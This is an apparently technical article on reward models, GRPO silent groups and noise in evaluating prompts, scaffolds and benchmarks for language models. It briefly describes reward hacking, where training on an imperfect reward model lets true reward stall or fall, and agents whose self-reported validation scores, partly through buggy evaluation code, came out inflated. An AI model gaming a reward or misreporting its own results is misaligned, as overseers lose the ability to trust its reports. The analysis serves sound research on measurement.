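Training on the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones, including one with an accuracy of 0.660 and a variance of 0.630. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With enough training on an imperfect reward, however, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, a case of reward hacking.

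After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the true gain. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the true gain, at 0.94. These figures rest on about half a dozen reward models, one of which was deliberately accurate and slow, which helps to explain the negative sign for accuracy. The 0.98 is also partly an effect of scale, because a reward with a wider spread turns the same change in the model's behavior into a larger gain. The correlation with the true reward doesn't have this problem, but it fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in four variants with a smaller model, Pythia-1B. So reward variance helps somewhat to predict true improvement, but much less than the main experiment suggests.

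The variance also depends on which language model produces the answers. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models and found variances of 0.50 to 0.64 with one version of Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0.26 to 0.34 with a version tuned to follow instructions. A different reward model raised the true reward most for each version, and a third did so for Pythia-1B, though its lead was within the noise. Ranking reward models without considering the language model to be trained can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

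Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every language model, so anyone choosing by variance alone would have picked it. It also had the lowest accuracy on the language models' answers. Training the first Llama version on it raised RM-Gemma-2B's own reward by 0.90, the largest gain of the four, but raised the true reward by 0.27, the smallest gain.

### What changes when training rescales the rewards

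Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment with RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They had made their accurate, low-variance reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that factor almost completely, so GRPO would have trained on this reward much as it trains on the true one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about methods that keep the scale of the rewards, but weak evidence about GRPO.

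They did repeat the comparison of public reward models with GRPO. With the first Llama version, the gains in true reward were all between 0.27 and 0.29, whereas under RLOO one reward model had been clearly ahead with 0.32. With Pythia-1B, the best reward model still led to a gain of 0.13 and the worst to 0.07. The choice of reward model mattered at least in the Pythia runs, but these runs don't show that variance was the reason.

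Other work confirms that the advantages don't depend on the reward's scale. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents using GRPO with an extra reward term, varied the term's weight over a tenfold range, and found no trend in the size of the resulting advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the advantages show only which answer scored higher.

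Dividing by the standard deviation can't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Suppose all the rewards for a prompt lie between 0.500 and 0.501 but rank the answers correctly. The variance is tiny, but dividing by the standard deviation restores full-size updates. If the model instead solves a prompt once in 1,000 tries, and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is larger, at about 0.03. Yet 99 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so they have no differences to rescale.

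The small differences also have to reflect more than noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives that, with GRPO's division, the error in the estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved training with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. On mathematics problems, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that dividing helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the difference at 7 billion was too small to detect. For someone about to use GRPO, the size of the reward variance therefore matters less than how often rewards differ within a group and whether those differences are larger than the noise.

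### How often a group is silent

The first of these can be calculated for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose a model writes $G = 8$ answers to a prompt and $k = 2$ of them are right. The mean reward is $k/G = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G = 0.43$, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The update combines the gradients from all eight answers, each weighted by its advantage.

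Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, noticed that the total simplifies. The right answers together have a weight of $k\sqrt{(G-k)/k}\,/\,G = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and the wrong answers have the same weight with a minus sign. The update on the prompt is therefore

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the right answers likelier and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity, because the factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all or none are. Without the division, the factor is the square of this, 0.25 for four right answers and 0.11 for one. Dividing thus gives relatively more weight to prompts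 that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as the size of the update, but this also depends on how different the right and wrong answers are, which varies from prompt to prompt.

A group is silent when $k = 0$ or $k = G$. If the answers are independent and each is right with probability $p$, all $G$ are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

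$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If a model solves a prompt 5 percent of the time, the probability that all eight answers in a group get the same reward is $0.05^8 + 0.95^8 = 0.66$, so about two thirds of the groups provide no reward signal for training. At a success rate of 50 percent, the probability is $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.8 percent.

Bay and Yearick also calculated the group sizes at which the average update reaches 90, 95 or 99 percent of what a very large group would produce. The silent rates in this table come from the formula above.

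| Success rate | Silent at $G = 8$ | $G$ for 90% | $G$ for 95% | $G$ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

A rough formula for the last three columns is $G \approx 1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted shortfall, such as 0.05 for 95 percent. It underestimates $G$ for small groups and extreme success rates. The table describes the average size of the update in a simplified model with one adjustable number per prompt, and doesn't cover how noisy the update's direction is. It is mainly useful for showing how much more sampling hard prompts need. A prompt with a 5 percent success rate needs about six times as many answers as one with a 50 percent rate to reach the same threshold.

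Real training sets contain plenty of hard and easy prompts. Big-Math is a collection of mathematics problems, and for 215,608 of them there are records of how often Llama-3.1-8B was right in 64 attempts. From these records, Bay and Yearick calculated the share of problems that would give a silent group:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

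Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent, close to the formula's result. Going from 8 answers to 64 requires eight times as much sampling and still leaves 17 percent of groups silent. Bay and Yearick are too pessimistic in assuming that the 11.2 percent of problems Llama solved either never or always would produce silent groups at any size. A problem with no successes in 64 attempts can easily have a true success rate of 2 percent, so a large enough group would sometimes include a correct answer.

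The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so the silent rate for a set of prompts is the average of the rates calculated for each prompt. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives too low a silent rate whenever prompts differ in difficulty. For example, if a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50 percent. The formula then gives a silent rate under 1 percent, although every group is silent.

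### A checkpoint that scored best and trained worst

Developers often have to choose one of several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from supervised training as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They usually choose the one that solves the most problems. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, describe a case where that checkpoint was the worst choice. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight, and repeated everything with three random seeds. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices for the next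 token are.

| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The last checkpoint, which was the most heavily trained, started with the best pass@1 but reached the lowest peak. The gap looks smaller in a more careful test after GRPO, with 128 attempts per problem. In that test, the first checkpoint scored 0.597 on pass@10, the second scored 0.643, the best of the five, and the last scored 0.553. All five scored lower after GRPO than before it, and the last one dropped the most.

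Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to silent groups. They define a threshold $p^*(G)$ as the success rate at which half of all groups are silent, found by solving $(1-p)^G + p^G = 1/2$. The threshold is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for 16 and 0.021 for 32, so doubling the group size roughly halves it. In the run they follow most closely, the last checkpoint's pass@1 had dropped to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200. At 0.020, the formula gives 85 percent silent groups for groups of eight. The model did not return to its earlier peak.

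They ran the same procedure on a larger model from another family, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before GRPO was between 0.351 and 0.413, at least four times the threshold, and all four checkpoints they trained improved slightly. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

A larger problem is that checking the threshold would not have given any warning. Before GRPO, the last Qwen checkpoint had a pass@1 of 0.187, more than twice the threshold and the safest-looking value of the five. Its success rate then halved in 50 steps, even though most groups should still have contained both right and wrong answers. Silent groups can explain why a model fails to improve but not why it got worse, because they produce no update.

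The formula also understates the silent rate here because Aphale and Liu put an average success rate into it. With that average, 0.187, it gives 19 percent. This checkpoint's pass@10 before GRPO was 0.700, so on average ten attempts at a problem all failed 30 percent of the time. Eight attempts must all fail at least as often, so the silent rate on those test problems was at least 30 percent.

Entropy before GRPO predicted the peak pass@10 better, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Aphale and Liu suggest treating a checkpoint with an entropy below 0.18 as risky, a cutoff they fitted to the Qwen results. Label smoothing, a technique that spreads some probability over all possible tokens, can raise entropy without helping. When they retrained the last checkpoint with it, pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, the highest starting score in the study, but the best pass@10 during GRPO fell to 0.214,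 the lowest peak.

All of these runs used filtered problems. Aphale and Liu had a checkpoint from the middle of the series attempt each candidate problem 16 times, and kept those it solved between 1 and 14 times. This removes many hopeless and trivial problems, but it is imprecise. A problem with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 56 percent chance of passing, and a group of eight attempts at it will all get the same reward two times out of three. The filter is also based on one checkpoint's results, and the others may succeed on different problems.

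### What to measure before a run

A pilot sample for this kind of training consists of several answers to each of many prompts. As an example, take 200 prompts drawn at random from the training set and 16 answers to each, or 3,200 answers. As with any pilot sample, the setup should match the one that training will use. Temperature matters especially, because a model that always picks its likeliest token gives the same answer every time, and the resulting accuracy shows nothing about variation. The pilot then provides these measurements:

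- **The success rate of each prompt**, as a histogram. The average alone can hide a set of prompts that the model either always or never solves.
- **The expected share of silent groups.** If $k$ of $n$ answers to a prompt are right, the share of possible groups of $G$ that are silent is $\left[\binom{k}{G} + \binom{n-k}{G}\right]/\binom{n}{G}$. A prompt solved once in 16 attempts would give a silent group of eight 50 percent of the time. Averaged over 200 prompts, this estimate has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.
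- **How many silent groups are all wrong and how many all right.** Groups that are all right waste computation on problems the model has already learned. If most are all wrong, the model may be too weak for the problems, or the checker may be rejecting good answers.
- **For graded rewards, the variance within prompts as a share of the total.** Razin and colleagues estimated this from 500 prompts with ten answers each. It matters most if training will keep the scale of the rewards.
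- **The entropy of the model's outputs**, if several checkpoints are competing. Low entropy is a reason for suspicion, but high entropy is no guarantee.

Measuring reward variation takes little compute compared with training. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained for 500 steps or more, with 128 prompts per step and at least 16 answers per prompt, so 3,200 answers are less than two steps' worth. A short trial of GRPO on each checkpoint is a more direct way to choose between them. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, the order of the Qwen checkpoints had already reversed at the first test, after 50 of the 400 steps.

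These measurements go out of date as the model learns. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call software tools and found that up to 80 percent of prompts gave no gradient, even though they had removed overly easy and hard prompts from at least one of the two training sets. Because this share changed during training, they consider filtering once beforehand unreliable. Kim and colleagues instead sample a few answers to each prompt at every training step and continue only with prompts that the model solves between 12.5 and 75 percent of the time. The range extends further below 50 percent than above it because hard prompts tend to become more informative as the model improves, while easy ones become less so.

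Even a team that keeps its current training method needs no extra effort to record the share of prompts whose answers differ in reward, which *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines for this purpose. If this share falls because the model gets every answer right on more prompts, the prompts have become too easy for it. If it falls because the model gets every answer wrong on more prompts, as presumably happened with the last Qwen checkpoint, the run is probably failing and someone should stop it.

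## Telling real differences from noise, and how much signal is enough

Scores in a pilot sample can vary widely even if all the candidates are equally good. A language model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, or a test may happen to contain questions that suit one program. Scoring each candidate several times shows how much of the spread is real, because only real differences persist from one measurement to the next.

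### Splitting the spread in two

Treat each measured score as a true score plus an error,

$$X_{ij} = T_i + E_{ij},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the $j$th score of candidate $i$, $T_i$ is the average that the candidate would get over endless measurements, and $E_{ij}$ is the error in one of them. The true scores have variance $\sigma_T^2$ across candidates, and the errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$. Statisticians call these two numbers variance components. Averaging $n$ scores per candidate divides the error variance by $n$, so the share of the variance in the averages that is real, called the reliability, is

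$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/n}.$$

Suppose the candidates are prompts for a language model, and the score is the percentage of 100 test questions that the model answers correctly, with new questions each time. The prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. At around 50 percent correct, sampling error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$, or 5 points. A single score then has a reliability of $4/(4+25) = 0.14$, so 86 percent of the variance is noise.

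Nobody knows these two standard deviations beforehand, but a pilot can estimate them:

1. Score 50 prompts four times each, using 100 new questions every time.
2. Compute the variance of each prompt's four scores. The average of these 50 variances estimates $\sigma_E^2$, which is 25 here.
3. Compute the variance of the 50 prompt averages. This estimates $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/4$, which is 10.25.
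4. Subtract a quarter of the result of step 2 from the result of step 3. This leaves $10.25 - 6.25 = 4$, the estimate of $\sigma_T^2$.

Policy information capacity involves a similar subtraction, with entropies in place of variances.

With normally distributed scores, the estimate of 4 has a standard error of about 2.2, so the true spread could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5 points. Scoring 25 prompts eight times each would give about the same precision, while scoring 100 prompts twice each would give less. The estimate can even be negative, which means the pilot has found no real differences.

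### What the winner is worth

A search that picks the best of $N$ candidates picks the one with the highest measured average. If the averages are normally distributed, the highest lies $e_N$ standard deviations above the mean on average, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner therefore looks better than the average candidate by

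$$e_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/n} = \frac{e_N\,\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}.$$

Only part of this lead is real. When true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the best prediction of a candidate's true lead is its measured lead times the reliability. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{expected true gain} = e_N\,\sigma_T\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

With 50 prompts and 100 questions each, the top-scoring prompt looks $2.25 \times \sqrt{29} = 12.1$ points better than the average prompt but is only $2.25 \times 2 \times \sqrt{0.138} = 1.7$ points better. With 2,500 questions each, the error falls to 1 point and the reliability rises to 0.8, so the top-scoring prompt looks 5.0 points better and is 4.0 points better. Comparing the two searches by their reported scores would therefore favor the first, even though it finds a worse prompt.

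A perfect measurement would give 4.5 points. The 100-question test still gives 37 percent of that because the formula contains the square root of the reliability, so a score that is mostly noise can be of some use.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derived the same formula and traced it to the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much selection will improve a herd. They tested it on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and Hu and Tang compared the versions' scores on small sets of questions with their scores on a larger set. With 16 questions, the top-scoring version's real lead over the average version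 was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the ratio where a few versions were extremely bad, because these widen the spread of scores without making the best version easier to identify.

The formula gives the gain over the average candidate, not over the starting point. This matters because most edits are harmful once the obvious improvements have been made. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first round improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If the average edit lowers the score by 3 points, a winner that is 1.7 points above average is still 1.3 points below the original.

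One remedy is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds a threshold. For independent errors, Hu and Tang give the best threshold for a single decision as

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a change and $\sigma_E^2$ is now the error variance of a measured gain. If the average change costs 1 point and the two variances are 25 and 4, the threshold is 6.25 points. If more questions reduce the error variance to 1, it is 0.25.

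Under the formula, scoring more candidates never makes the expected winner worse. If the reliability is zero, the winner is an average candidate. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) describes an image-classification experiment in which a brute-force search produced the highest selection scores and the worst final results. The paper attributes this to picking the maximum from thousands of noisy scores. Noise can explain the high scores, but the poor results need another cause, such as worse candidates. The paper acknowledges that it lacks the control experiment that would separate the two.

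### Noisy answers and lucky questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a test score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, and data noise comes from having only a finite sample of questions. Repeating the same questions reveals only prediction noise. A deterministic program gets the same score on the same 100 questions every time, so a pilot that repeated them would measure a reliability of 1, even if a different 100 questions would reverse the ranking. A pilot therefore needs several separate batches of questions.

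Every candidate should face the same batches, however. Otherwise one prompt may beat another because its questions were easier. For two candidates A and B that answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores on each question. With errors of 5 points each and no correlation, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 3.2.

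For the 50 prompts, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that four fifths of the error variance is shared and doesn't affect their ranking. The remaining error variance would be 5 instead of 25, which would raise the reliability of a 100-question score from 0.14 to 0.44 and the expected true gain from 1.7 to 3.0 points, with no additional questions per prompt. A pilot can estimate the remaining variance by subtracting each batch's average from all the scores on that batch before step 2. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls the noise that can change the order of candidates "relative error". Absolute error also includes noise that raises or lowers all the scores together, which matters for a fixed target such as 80 percent correct but not for a ranking.

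*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of scoring every candidate on the same data. It describes a system that evolves machine-learning programs for competitions on the website Kaggle. In one version, the agents writing the programs reported their own validation scores, using data splits that could differ between programs. The system's average percentile on the competition leaderboards was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. In the full version, the system scored every program on the same hidden data and reserved further data for the final choice. Its average percentile was 71.8 after 24 hours and later rose to 76.0. Choosing the final program on the reserved data instead of the search data made little difference, which suggests that the search had not overfitted its data much. The full version also prevented bugs in the agents' evaluation code from producing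 perfect scores, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

Scoring every prompt on the same questions doesn't remove every kind of luck, because one prompt may happen to suit those questions. A search that reuses them will find such prompts even if the scoring is deterministic. Hu and Tang scored answers by fixed rules and reused one selection set throughout each run. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

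The same problem occurred in GEPA, a published prompt optimizer. With 16 validation questions, its apparent improvement on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2. Restarting GEPA from its own best programs gave apparent improvements of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

Using more questions made the reported gains more accurate, but did not always lead to better programs. In the loops with the smaller Qwen model, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points, the increase made no clear difference. GEPA didn't benefit from more questions either, at a fixed budget. It built a pool of 91 programs with 16 questions but only 9 with 256, and the additional search apparently made up for the noise.

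Hu and Tang suggest finishing a run by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the search never used. This takes 128 evaluations and removes the average bias from the reported gain. In their runs with 16 selection questions, it reduced the typical error in that gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points; that would take a few hundred questions.

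### A search that picked lucky scaffolds

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The scaffolds had to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, using up to ten model calls per question. During the search, each scaffold attempted the 2024 questions three times, for 90 attempts in all. Two of the search methods, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, evolved scaffolds from earlier ones. A third asked a language model for 50 independent scaffolds and kept the best.

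On the 2025 questions, each method's winning scaffold scored more than 10 points lower than it had during the search. Majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and did best on the test.

Given the formula, a drop of this size is unsurprising. Gideoni and colleagues calculate that reducing the noise to half a point would take more than 60 runs per question, which implies an error of at least 2.2 points with three runs. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about $2.25 \times 2.2 = 5$ points better than it is. The 2025 questions were probably also harder, which would explain why majority voting lost 5 points. Together, luck and harder questions account for a drop of about 10 points. The winning scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions also fell when Gideoni and colleagues ran the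 scaffolds ten times on each question. On the test, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 percent probability of being better than the one from independent sampling.

A single evaluation of a scaffold already costs between $1 and $10, and running every scaffold 60 times on each question would cost more than 20 times as much. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a two-stage "cascade", in which every candidate gets a small evaluation and only those that look competitive get a larger one. To compare candidates, they estimate the probability that each would beat all the others. This helped independent sampling find a scaffold that kept its advantage over the earlier winners on the test, though it only matched majority voting with ten answers. Two-stage evaluation can identify the best candidate in a pool more reliably, but it doesn't improve the candidates themselves.

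The benefit also appears in the prompt example. The table compares ways of using 5,000 question evaluations, again with new questions for every score. The leads and gains are relative to the average prompt, and the last row is approximate.

| Plan | Winner's measured lead | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 100 questions each | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| 20 prompts, 250 questions each | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 prompts, 500 questions each | 4.6 | 2.1 |
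| 5 prompts, 1,000 questions each | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 prompts, 50 questions each, then the best 10 on 250 new questions each | 6.5 | 2.3 |

The larger evaluation has to use new measurements because luck has already inflated the survivors' first scores. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, in a search for reward functions. With three random seeds per task, the best scores were 0.707 for CMA-ES and 0.610 for random search. With ten new seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher. The final winners scored 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search, which reversed the order of the two methods. Selection by luck explains why the CMA-ES scores fell but not why the random-search scores rose, so the new seeds may have suited the random-search finalists better.

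Two-stage evaluation is useful when it moves effort from hopeless candidates to promising ones. Holding back part of an already small test instead leaves fewer questions for each decision. Hu and Tang chose each winner on one half of a 16-question selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half, so each decision used eight questions. These runs ended 1.6 points worse on average than runs that accepted every apparent improvement, though the difference was within the noise.

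Gideoni and colleagues also advise basing final results on at least 300 question evaluations, which for AIME means running the 30 questions ten times. This reduces prediction noise, but there are still only 30 different questions, so a scaffold that happens to suit them will keep its advantage however many times it answers them.

### Which benchmarks can rank models

The same comparison of spread with noise helps identify benchmarks that can rank language models. Developers often train small models on different datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that did best. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested when this works, using models trained on 25 datasets. They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over the last few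 training checkpoints, also divided by the average.

They then checked how often a benchmark ranked two datasets the same way with small models as with models of 1 billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the small models' signal-to-noise ratio, but correlated only weakly with signal or noise alone. On GSM8K, where the larger models' ratio was 1.2, models of 150 million parameters ranked the datasets the same way as the larger models 46 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, the larger models' ratio was 21 and the agreement was 93 percent.

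Noise alone would produce a ratio of about 4 among 25 equally good models, because the range of 25 normally distributed scores is about 3.9 standard deviations. The range also grows with the number of models, so it is risky to compare ratios from different studies. A high ratio isn't sufficient on its own, because a test can separate large models well even when small models barely predict their order. On SQuAD, a reading test, the larger models had a ratio of 24, but the agreement was only 60 percent.

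Adding questions can make a benchmark worse. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by their signal-to-noise ratios. Using only the top 16 subjects gave a higher ratio than the full test and raised the agreement by 2.6 percentage points. In 20 subjects, at least 5 percent of the questions contain errors, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

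Adding questions also fails when the noise comes from something else. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variance in agents' results into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. On nine benchmarks, the reliability for ranking particular pairs of model and scaffold was 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking the underlying models it was only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to such combinations and $a$ the number of scaffolds, then even with unlimited tasks the reliability can't exceed

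$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.67 with two. On the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Most of the benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, so these figures are quite uncertain.

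A team running a search has to decide where the winning candidate needs to work. A team evolving prompts for one agent can treat that agent's quirks as part of the measurement. If it wants the prompts to work in other agents too, it has to test them in several.

Reliability depends on the candidates as well as the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that 21 language models used as judges scored within 13.5 percentage points of each other on one benchmark but were spread over 60.4 points on another. On the first benchmark, small differences in score cause large changes in rank. Ranks become similarly unstable as a search converges and its candidates become more alike. If the true spread of the prompts falls from 2 points to 1, the reliability of a 2,500-question score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A score that passed the pilot may therefore need more questions later in the search.

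### When scoring again makes a search worse

Measuring a candidate again can also do harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) analyzes a simple evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one string of $n$ bits, makes a randomly changed copy at each step, and switches to the copy if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability $q$, noise flips one random bit before the string gets its score.

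The algorithm can score its current string again for every comparison or keep using the first score. If it scores again, the expected running time grows faster than any polynomial in $n$ unless the noise is extremely rare, with a rate of at most the order of $\log n / n^2$. If it keeps the first score and changes one bit at a time, Antipov and Doerr proved that the expected number of steps is at most

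$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2} + \frac{3q}{2(1-q)}.$$

For 100 bits and noise in a tenth of evaluations, the formula gives about 13,600 steps, compared with 10,000 without noise.

Suppose the current string starts with 50 ones, but noise flips the tenth bit when the algorithm re-evaluates it, so it scores 9. A copy that has lost most of its leading ones now looks just as good, and the algorithm switches to it. If the algorithm had kept the stored score of 50, it would have rejected that copy. It could still accept a damaged copy if noise undid the damage during scoring, but the stored score would then protect the other ones until a later change repaired the damage.

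The proof covers this one problem and two kinds of bit-flipping noise. For noise that can flip several bits at once, it requires the noise to be weaker than the algorithm's changes. In the most extreme case it covers, noise flips 0.39 bits per evaluation on average, while the algorithm flips 1.4. The proof also relies on a lucky score always being the true score of some nearby string, which the search can eventually reach. On a test with random questions, a lucky score may be higher than any candidate's true score, and a search that never rechecked it could get stuck. Antipov and Doerr mention an ant-colony algorithm that essentially fails to find shortest paths under noise unless it re-evaluates.

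Their result concerns replacing one noisy score with another, so it isn't an argument against averaging several scores. It is consistent with some of Hu and Tang's findings. When an instruction gets a lucky score on a reused set of questions, later versions have to beat that score, which may already protect the search from many harmful changes. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new questions every round, the final gain did not improve. Acceptance thresholds calibrated on pilot runs didn't help either, and with 16 questions, runs that used them ended 2.1 points worse on average (standard error 1.1).

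### Setting the pass mark

Whether a score is reliable enough depends on how many candidates the search can try and how much improvement it needs. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gain over the starting candidate that is worth having, and $\mu$ the average candidate's true score minus the starting candidate's. The best of $N$ candidates is expected to deliver this gain if $\mu + e_N\sigma_T\sqrt{\text{reliability}} \ge \Delta$, so the pass mark is

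$$\text{reliability} \ge \left(\frac{\Delta - \mu}{e_N\,\sigma_T}\right)^2.$$

This applies when $\Delta$ is greater than $\mu$; otherwise an average candidate is already good enough. To use it:

1. Estimate $\sigma_T$, $\sigma_E$ and $\mu$ from the pilot, scoring the starting candidate along with the others.
2. Choose $\Delta$ and a possible value of $N$, and calculate the pass mark. If it is 1 or more, measurement alone can't deliver the gain with that many candidates.
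3. Otherwise, write $\rho$ for the pass mark and calculate the number of measurements per candidate, $n = \dfrac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2}\cdot\dfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}$.
4. Multiply $n$ by $N$ and by the cost of a measurement, compare the result with the budget, and try other values of $N$.

The next table does this for the prompts. We assume that the average prompt is as good as the starting one, that a gain of 3 points is worth having, and that every score uses new questions.

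| Prompts tried | Reliability needed | Questions per prompt | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1,140 | 22,700 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 730 | 21,900 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 270 | 53,200 |

The same goal requires a reliability of 0.95 with 10 prompts and 0.30 with 200, so no single threshold suits every search. A team that can run 25,000 question evaluations could try 20, 30 or 50 prompts. With only 5,000, it would have to accept a smaller gain, reduce the noise by scoring every prompt on the same questions, or evaluate in two stages.

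The pilot's estimate of the true spread, $\sigma_T$, is itself uncertain. If the spread is 1.3 points instead of 2, even measuring 50 prompts perfectly would yield a gain of only 2.9 points, and no test set could raise it to 3. The team would need more candidates or more varied ones. Repeating the calculation with a low estimate of $\sigma_T$ is sensible before committing a large budget.

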